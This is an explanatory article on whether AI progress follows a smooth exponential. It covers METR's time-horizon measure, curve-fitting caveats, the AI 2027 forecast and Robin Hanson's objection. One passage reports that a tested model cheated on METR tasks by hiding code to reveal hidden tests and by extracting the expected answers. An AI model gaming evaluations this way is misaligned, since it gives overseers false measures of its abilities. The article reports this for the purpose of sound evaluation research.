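# Is AI Progress a Smooth Exponential? Robin Hanson's Objection and Other Criticisms of Short-Timeline Forecasts

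## How a growth curve becomes a predicted date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters choose different levels, such as AI that can do most of the work of human experts, or AI that can take over the research that improves AI. A looser term, transformative AI, covers systems that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Short timelines put such systems within roughly ten years. Many of them extrapolate a trend. The forecaster fits a curve to past values of some measure of AI ability and extends it until it reaches a level that seems high enough. The curve is usually a smooth exponential, which doubles at regular intervals.

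Critics of that choice disagree about what to expect instead. Some expect progress to come in jumps, while others expect it to be slow or to level off soon. Still others think an exponential is too slow, because AI that helps with AI research should increase the growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson, who has made one of the most developed objections to short timelines, expects slow progress made of many small gains.

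A trend forecast has four parts: a numerical measure that rises as AI becomes more capable, a curve that fits the measure's past values, a threshold at which the forecaster says the predicted capability has arrived, and a claim that the curve will hold until it reaches that threshold. A critic can accept three of these and reject the fourth. Past data bear much more directly on the measure and the curve than on the threshold, which no system has yet reached, or on the claim that the curve will hold, which concerns the future.

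*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tracks AI progress by the length of software task that an AI can complete. That length has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to create value for a company after about that long. If the trend continues, their central estimate is that AI will be able to do month-long software tasks in mid-2029. They attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the gap between test tasks and real work, neither of which their statistical error bars include.

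### Smooth, lumpy and exponential

Imagine a measure that stands at 1 today and that somebody reads once a year. The rows below are five possible histories of it.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 28.8 | 95.6 | 415 |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 32 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 21.6 |
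| Lumpy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so every doubling takes the same time, here one year. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value instead of adding to it, exponential growth is a straight line. This is why people on both sides of this debate talk about extending straight lines.

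In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before (10% less in the table's example). After two years, the superexponential curve in the table is barely ahead of the exponential, and after six years it is more than six times as high.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out close to exponential, then slows and approaches a ceiling. It grows fastest at its inflection point. The table uses the logistic sigmoid, the usual form, which has its inflection point at half the ceiling. Here that is 16, which the curve reaches shortly before year five. In year two the sigmoid is at 3.7 and the exponential is at 4, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide.

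Progress is smooth when it consists of many small gains, so that the measure stays close to a simple curve. It is lumpy when a few large advances account for much of the total gain, with quiet periods between them. Growth can be smooth without being exponential, and lumpy growth can have the same average rate as an exponential. The straight line is smooth, yet its doublings take one year, then two, then four. The lumpy row ends at the same value as the exponential row and also averages a doubling a year over the six years, although it doesn't grow in four of them. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the lumpy row gives a doubling time of 12.4 months, against 12 for the true exponential. These fitted doubling times are too close to distinguish the two histories, so one has to look at how far the readings stray from the line.

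Speed is a further matter. A measure that doubled once every ten years would be smooth, exponential and slow.

### The time horizon

The best-known recent forecasts are based on an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities of AI systems. The time horizon reflects how difficult a task the AI can manage, not how long it can work unattended. METR corrects that misreading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates.

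METR begins with a collection of software tasks, 170 in its 2025 paper, each with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. One of the easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A much harder one, rated at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR then pays professionals with relevant experience to do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged collection use an expert's estimate because there was no usable measured time.

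The AI systems attempt the same tasks, several times each. Only success or failure counts, and the time that the AI takes plays no part. Success rates fall as tasks get longer for people, and METR fits a curve to that fall. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the AI's 50% horizon, the fitted probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success drops with length. When *t* equals *h* the fraction is one half, whatever β may be, and that is how METR reads off the horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%; Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. Take five as a round figure. An AI of that kind would succeed on about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and on about 64% of tasks half as long, so the horizon marks the middle of a gradual decline and not a wall.

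Even the 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a model's results vary widely. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

So far the calculation concerns one AI at a time. The growth trend appears only when METR plots each system's horizon, on a logarithmic axis, against its release date and fits a line through the points. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential is a finding from the data rather than an assumption of the method. The S-shaped success curve from the previous step describes how a single AI performs on short and long tasks. It would have the same shape whether or not horizons were growing from one system to the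 next, so it isn't evidence about progress over time.

### From the curve to the date

Once the measure is growing exponentially, the date follows from a short piece of algebra. Call the present value *x*, the doubling time *d* and the threshold *T*. After a time *t* the measure stands at x × 2^(t/d). The forecaster wants the moment when this equals *T*. Dividing both sides by *x* gives 2^(t/d) = T/x, and taking the base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings, gives

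time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / present value)

Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours and the threshold is 2,048 hours, about a working year. The threshold is 128 times the current horizon, so the horizon has to double seven times (2⁷ = 128). At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months.

The starting point of 16 hours is METR's lower bound for one 2026 model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has since added far longer tasks, and gives the plot's doubling time as four months. The 2,048-hour threshold is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that an AI with a one-year horizon on software tasks could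 do most expert work, or that a shorter horizon would not be enough.

If the true threshold is twice as high as the forecaster thought, or the true present value half as high, the predicted date moves back by only one doubling time. A forecaster can therefore be vague about the threshold and still name a fairly narrow range of years, provided that growth really is exponential and fast. An error in the doubling time matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

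The best-known short-timeline forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding early in 2027 and then its research, and surpass people at every mental task within about a year. In one ending, the companies keep racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down enough to keep it under control. The five writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later. They describe their forecast for 2025 and 2026 as heavily informed by "extrapolating straight lines", and for the later part they add the effects of AI on AI research.

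*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding work of the company's best engineer, only much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the time horizon such a system would need on METR's tasks. Nikola Jurkovic's central figure was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, attributes this range to Lifland's doubt that METR's tasks represent real work well. An AI might therefore need a much longer horizon on the tests to manage a few months in practice. In working hours, the two central figures differ by a factor of about 80, or 6.3 doublings. With a plain exponential and the supplement's median of 4.5 months per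 doubling, the predicted dates would differ by about 28 months.

### What a critic can dispute

Some critics reject the measure. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests imply. If the real-world horizon were always an eighth of the test horizon, the predicted date would be three doubling times too early, but the forecast would otherwise be sound. But Naam also thinks the gap is widening, which would mean that the real-world horizon doubles more slowly and the delay could be much longer.

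Someone who expects jumps can accept both the measure and its average growth rate, but cannot use them to predict a precise date. A series like the lumpy row above may stay flat for years and then cross the threshold in one step, so the average is a poor guide to the year of crossing.

The objection that growth will be slow is easy to confuse with the last one because people often use "no sudden breakthrough" as shorthand for both. A critic can accept that progress is smooth and still think that the forecaster has the doubling time wrong, or that the doubling time will lengthen as each gain requires more money, computing power and research than the one before. Hanson makes this objection too, arguing against both sudden jumps and fast progress.

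Levelling off is a more serious problem for the forecast than slower growth. A longer doubling time postpones the date, but if growth follows a sigmoid whose ceiling is below the threshold, it never reaches the threshold and the formula has no solution. The ceiling is hard to know in advance. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its horizons because it sees no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. These are fair reasons not to trust a fitted ceiling, but they don't show that there is no ceiling.

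If progress is accelerating, extrapolating an exponential gives too late a date. People cite evidence such as METR's estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Accelerating and slowing effects can also operate together. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland expects the growth of investment, chips and research staff to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a good deal of work by then. He also gives about a 90% probability that the time horizon will grow superexponentially relative to those inputs. The predicted date depends on which effect is larger.

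## The evidence for a smooth exponential, and what its scale measures

METR's time-horizon data are the main evidence that AI progress has followed a smooth exponential. The tasks in its 2025 paper came from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps of software work, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password, and take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to thirty hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues timed the tasks using more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Each AI tried each task about eight times.

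They measured 12 systems that were among the most capable when they came out, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its o3 in 2025. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold increase, or about 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. A least-squares line through the logarithms of all the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. The line's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, is at least 0.96. A straight line through the horizons in hours and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly.

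Each horizon has a wide margin of error, but the errors are correlated. An easier set of tasks would have raised every system's horizon and left the slope about the same, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. They found nearly the same slope for 80% horizons, which doubled every 204 days. They also checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bug fixes from open-source software. Growth was exponential there too, but horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect that the people who rated the easiest fixes underestimated how long those fixes take, which would make early systems look weaker than they were and growth look faster.

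An R² of 0.96 is weaker evidence for a constant doubling time than it looks. If a quantity doubles once a year for four years and then twice a year for three, its growth rate has doubled, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its eight yearly values has an R² of 0.97. METR's fit does rule out growth anywhere near linear in hours, but it can't rule out a change in the growth rate along the way.

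### The slope depends on the start date

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-measured 14 systems, the oldest from 2023, and kept its earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The table below gives METR's doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR reports them. The last column converts the doubling times into growth per year.

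| Systems released since | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (days) | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

If all the systems lay on one exponential, the estimated doubling time would not depend on the start date, apart from noise. The change of pace is visible without a regression. Between GPT-2 and the first GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new tasks, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in about 49 months, or once every 7.3 months. It then doubled 6.5 times in about 32 months, or once every five months, to reach 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

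It is harder to say how much faster growth has become. Part of the difference between the two versions comes from the change in tasks. On the new collection, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also has human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. In a note on the method's limits that METR (2026) published the same month, Thomas Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

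The shortest period also has the fewest systems. Kwa and colleagues had only seven systems for 2024 and early 2025 and put little confidence in the slope for that period. They recommended that, if the faster growth continued, researchers run a change-point analysis, a statistical test of whether a slope changed at some date. Without such a test, anyone who starts the line in 2024 has picked the date after seeing the data.

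Even so, the data don't look like one exponential with a fixed doubling time. The simplest reading is slower exponential growth until about 2023 and faster growth since, though a curve that accelerates throughout, or a single jump in 2024, might fit about as well. A forecaster who extends "the trend" therefore has to choose between growth of 3.6 times and 17 times a year, and can't tell from the chart which to use.

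Later measurements still show the gap. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on 26 systems up to April 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR's fit omits any system with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurement. Those systems might be the most informative about the current pace, and omitting them for scoring too high will, if anything, flatten the line.

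In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while the systems remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

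### A straight line on another scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the same years but doesn't measure progress in doublings. It combines many benchmarks into one score using item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimate how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, unlike METR's approach, the index doesn't tie ability to an outside unit such as hours, so it can pool many tests but its scores are harder to interpret.

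Epoch estimates that the best systems have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives that figure and another from OpenAI's internal version of the index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A fixed number of points a year is linear growth. Progress looks exponential on METR's chart and linear on Epoch's because the two charts use different scales.

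The table shows how this works for an AI with a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles in each period.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the horizon | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of tasks no longer than the horizon | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% |

The hours grow exponentially, while their logarithm rises linearly, by one each period. The bottom row assumes that half of all tasks take an hour or less and that each doubling of length brings half of the remaining tasks within reach. By this measure, the same AI makes large gains at first and small ones later. A linear measure can also be converted into an exponential one. If the Epoch index rises by 14 points a year, then 2 raised to the power of (index ÷ 14) doubles every year.

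The analysis in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) depends on the share of AI research tasks that an AI can perform. Tadepalli estimates how fast this share grows by combining METR's horizon trend with the distribution of human completion times, assuming that longer tasks become rarer according to a power law. In that model, the share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

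Changing the scale doesn't change a predicted date if the forecaster converts both the curve and the threshold. For example, an exponential in hours that reaches 167 hours in a given month becomes a straight line in log hours that reaches log 167 in the same month. The scale matters when a forecaster chooses a curve because it is simple. A straight line in index points and a straight line in hours are both simple but give different forecasts, so the forecaster needs a reason to expect steady growth on one scale rather than another.

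Hours are easy to understand, and people can use them to set a threshold such as a month of work. The case for using the logarithm of task length is that AI systems' success rates fall by roughly equal amounts each time the length is multiplied by the same factor, so equal ratios of length are roughly equal steps in difficulty. On that view, AI has been improving at a fairly steady pace, and "exponential" describes how human working time relates to difficulty as much as it describes AI.

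Neither scale may be the right one for measuring economic effects. Kwa writes in his note that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will require more human work.

Growth on an index may not stay linear either. METR found the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's models during a study inside the company from August to October 2026. It used Anthropic's own benchmark index and compared recent progress with the year and a half before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's warnings that the index favours work that is easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on which models are included. The blogger TheZvi,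 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could also be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The blogger thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading untenable.

### Is every tenfold step equally hard?

In its success curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it, so every tenfold increase in task length counts as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never go down. They used the same curve for all 26 systems. They also fitted a fuller model that gives each task its own difficulty and accounts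 for similarities between tasks in the same family.

The resulting curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The half-hour tasks in METR's collection are hardly more difficult for an AI than the two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

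To test whether the extra flexibility was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. Both of their models beat a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they used, though often by margins within the statistical uncertainty. Most of the gain comes from GPT-4-era systems, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon falls outside METR's original confidence interval.

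Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed, and one of their results supports a steady trend. Their model gives each AI an ability score on a scale without units, much like Epoch's. When they stretch and shift those scores to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons, the two series agree almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The published horizons are closer to these ability scores than to the horizons they calculate with the spline. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR, by assuming a straight line, may have been measuring ability and reporting it in hours.

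If they are right, the chart is better evidence that ability has risen steadily than that AI can do tasks of any particular length. The length matters for a forecast because the threshold is a number of hours. No task in METR's collection at that time took longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the nearly straight relationship. The relationship could be flat between 30 and 167 hours, in which case an AI would cross that range quickly, or it could be steep.

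### Half the time, or nearly always

GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon are typical. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, if repeated attempts at a task were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%.

For a job where mistakes are expensive, the useful figure is the horizon at a much higher success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A half-life would mean that an AI's risk of failure is the same in each minute of a task, counted in human time, just as a radioactive atom's risk of decay is constant. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon one sixty-ninth of it. METR's logistic curve is shallower. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, that curve puts the 99%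 horizon at about one two-hundredth. For an AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes with a half-life and three and a half minutes on METR's curve.

METR can't say which is closer to the truth. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect AI scores 98%, so its measured 99% horizon is zero.

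METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because, as Kwa acknowledges, the two estimates are not fully independent. METR derives both from one fitted curve with two adjustable parameters. Gains on very long tasks can even lower an AI's 80% horizon by making that curve shallower.

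### Long tasks, noisy timings and cheating

The measurements are least certain for the newest systems. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on those tasks, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa comments that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

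In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated its horizon estimates for recent models by as much as a quarter. It also examined how other reasonable choices would change the results. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, was the most sensitive to these choices.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
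| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and corrected lengths together | 5 h 20 min |

The nine-hour figure is odd because better results on easy tasks make the horizon shorter. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. With no tasks above 30 hours to lower the curve at the long end, the estimated horizon rises.

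The correction for task lengths accounts for the wide variation in human timings. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With that much noise, METR has probably overestimated the tasks with the highest recorded lengths, but it is very unsure how large the correction should be. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of public research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

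These corrections are modest on a logarithmic scale. Lowering a horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, or less than five months of growth at a doubling every four months. The corrections affect the slope more, because most of them lower the newest horizons and barely change older ones, so growth since 2024 would be somewhat slower than METR's 89-day doubling time implies. METR regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations, often changing the estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

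Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR warned that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

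Suppose, for example, that an AI makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. On a logistic curve with METR's usual slope, the corresponding horizons are about 5, 11 and 21 hours. The gap between 5 and 21 hours is about two doublings, and more task data wouldn't close it, because it comes from the choice of how to count cheating.

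By September, METR was using other kinds of tests. METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and assessing a set of conceptual arguments. These tests can show what a new system does well, but five tasks can't replace a six-year series.

### Clean tests and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scorers, which makes them tidier than most jobs, and none requires working with other people. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, a scarce resource or no way to check one's answer. After adjusting for task length, they found that each additional point of messiness lowered success rates by about eight percentage points.

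The rate of improvement, however, was similar for messier and cleaner tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. This is METR's best reply to the charge that its trend exists only in artificial tests, but even the messier tasks were not very messy. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Messiness also doesn't always make a task harder for AI. When the researchers scrambled the file names in a search task and made the question vaguer, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for a report under a slightly wrong name and then guessed.

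The human times measure how long tasks take newcomers. On a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI systems' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 16-hour horizon would equal about one to three hours of work for an experienced employee. The horizon also varies by field. Kwa reports that it is about the same in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, from different starting levels.

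The evidence is thinnest for work that isn't scored automatically. In METR's November tests, AI systems were asked to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives figures from OpenAI's own research. The company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models.

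Applying METR's formula to these percentages gives a rough check. If the midpoints of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and the later figures are from October, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months. The later horizon is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, but the implied doubling time of five months is close to METR's trend. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam bases his claim of a widening gap on the 80% horizon. He finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than it did in forecasts based on METR's chart.

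So the same data can support either side, depending on the success rate chosen. The 80% result is less secure because all four percentages are below 50%, so the formula has to extrapolate well beyond them. OpenAI adds that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. If they assigned harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

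## Robin Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson judges AI progress by the share of paid work that machines do, and on that measure he has seen little sign that human-level AI is near. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then NASA. He argues that AI improves through many small gains, and that decades of them have covered only a small part of the distance to human ability. At a steady pace, the rest would take a century or more.

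Hanson's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have varied somewhat. His *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) put it at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries. He gave much the same answer in an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). In an undated contribution to TheBlaze, a US news site, he gave a median of roughly 2150, said he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. In a July 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he agreed that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100 (*Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira's annotated transcript). The dated statements all predate METR's time-horizon paper and AI 2027, so none is a reply to either, and Hanson may have changed his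 mind since.

Much of Hanson's writing on AI argues against a different prediction, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defended in a blog debate with him in 2008. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nicknamed "foom", one AI project finds a powerful idea and quickly grows from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world combined. Hanson rejects both foom and short timelines, but someone could reject foom and still expect human-level AI within ten years, spread across many companies. Bergal (2019), one of his two interviewers at AI Impacts, suspects that Hanson's long timeline accounts for much of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk.

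### Many small gains

Hanson reads research on the economics of innovation as showing that most of the value comes from many small improvements, with a bigger one now and then. He told AI Impacts that the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 rose fairly smoothly, and that the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Even a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads out its effect.

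He sees no reason to treat AI as an exception, because he thinks intelligence has many parts. Most of the tools people learn at school or use at work are specialised, and together they are worth more than the few general ones. If minds are similar, improving one part improves the whole only slightly. Finding one essential part of a mind would be a great discovery if there were only ten, but no single discovery could matter much if there were 100,000. Hanson suspects that people favour the simpler view because they picture intelligence as the gift of an exceptional mathematician like John von Neumann.

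The human species looks like a counterexample, since it overtook the other apes quickly by evolutionary standards. Hanson replies that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture. On his account, modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking took our ancestors past a threshold where they could accumulate culture, which produced the rest of their advantage. This reply preserves his view of the brain but somewhat weakens his view of progress, because it means that small changes can have very large effects once they cross a threshold. He says he would reconsider if someone found an important architectural difference between human and primate brains, or showed him single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

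### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was an example of such an innovation. This DeepMind program learned the board game Go without studying human games or using anything else people had learned about Go, and it played better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky argued that such a fast gain fit his prediction much better than Hanson's.

In a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that one large event is weak evidence of how often large events happen. A single big earthquake, for example, shouldn't change estimates of the overall distribution of earthquakes much. Two big AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

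Whether Hanson is right depends on how often large advances would occur under each hypothesis. Suppose an advance as large as AlphaGo Zero occurs in 10% of years if AI is no lumpier than other fields, and in 40% of years if it is much lumpier. Seeing one then multiplies the odds in favour of lumpy AI by four, but each year without one multiplies them by two thirds. After one big advance and four quiet years, the odds are about 0.8 times what they were at the start. Anyone who remembers only the big advance will overestimate how lumpy AI is. By 2019 Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but considered it consistent with the previous seventy years of computing.

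Yudkowsky had also complained, on Sam Harris's podcast, that nothing short of the world ending seemed able to change Hanson's mind. Hanson responded by proposing a test. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, citations should be spread more unequally among its papers than among those in other fields. He quoted a paper in *Science* that divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year and found that the results for most disciplines lie on the same curve. The curve is close to a lognormal distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones. Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to fit it about as well as papers in other fields, but he gave no figures for them.

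Even if they do fit, large advances may still matter a great deal. In a lognormal distribution where the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.1, the top 1% of papers receive about 11% of all citations, and the top 10% receive about 43%. Hanson considers citations not very lumpy because the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small part of the total, but someone worried about breakthroughs could find the same distribution less reassuring.

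Hanson raised a deeper problem with the test himself, in a note added to the post. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field. The biggest advance of the year would get the same share of citations whether it was enormous or barely better than the next one, and the curves would match however much the fields differed. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence for it. Three days later he added that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. In the 2019 interview he allowed that fields may differ in lumpiness in a more fundamental way that citations don't reveal. If so, the matching curves are weak evidence that AI resembles other fields, because the curves would match even if AI were different.

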